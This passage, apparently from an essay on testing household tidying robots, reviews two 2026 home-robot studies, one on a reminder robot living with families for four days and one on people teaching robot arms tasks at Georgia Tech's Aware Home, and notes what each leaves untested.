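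Some studies have covered parts of such a test. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a robot stayed with each of eight families for about four days and gave reminders on its own, following a plan made for that family. In interviews afterward, parents and children described how they had responded to it and what they would want from long-term use. The robot did not tidy. Four days also may not include a weekend or a shopping trip, and they are too few to learn whether people stop correcting a robot.

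*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a study in which participants taught tasks to a pair of robot arms over three visits to the Aware Home, a research house at Georgia Tech. On the last visit, they made up tasks of their own. One of the study's questions was how closely people's predictions of the robot's performance matched what it then did. A tidying test could use the same measure, because a resident who knows which placements the robot tends to get wrong has fewer places to check. But nobody lived in the house during the lessons, so the study could not track a household's own arrangement from week to week.
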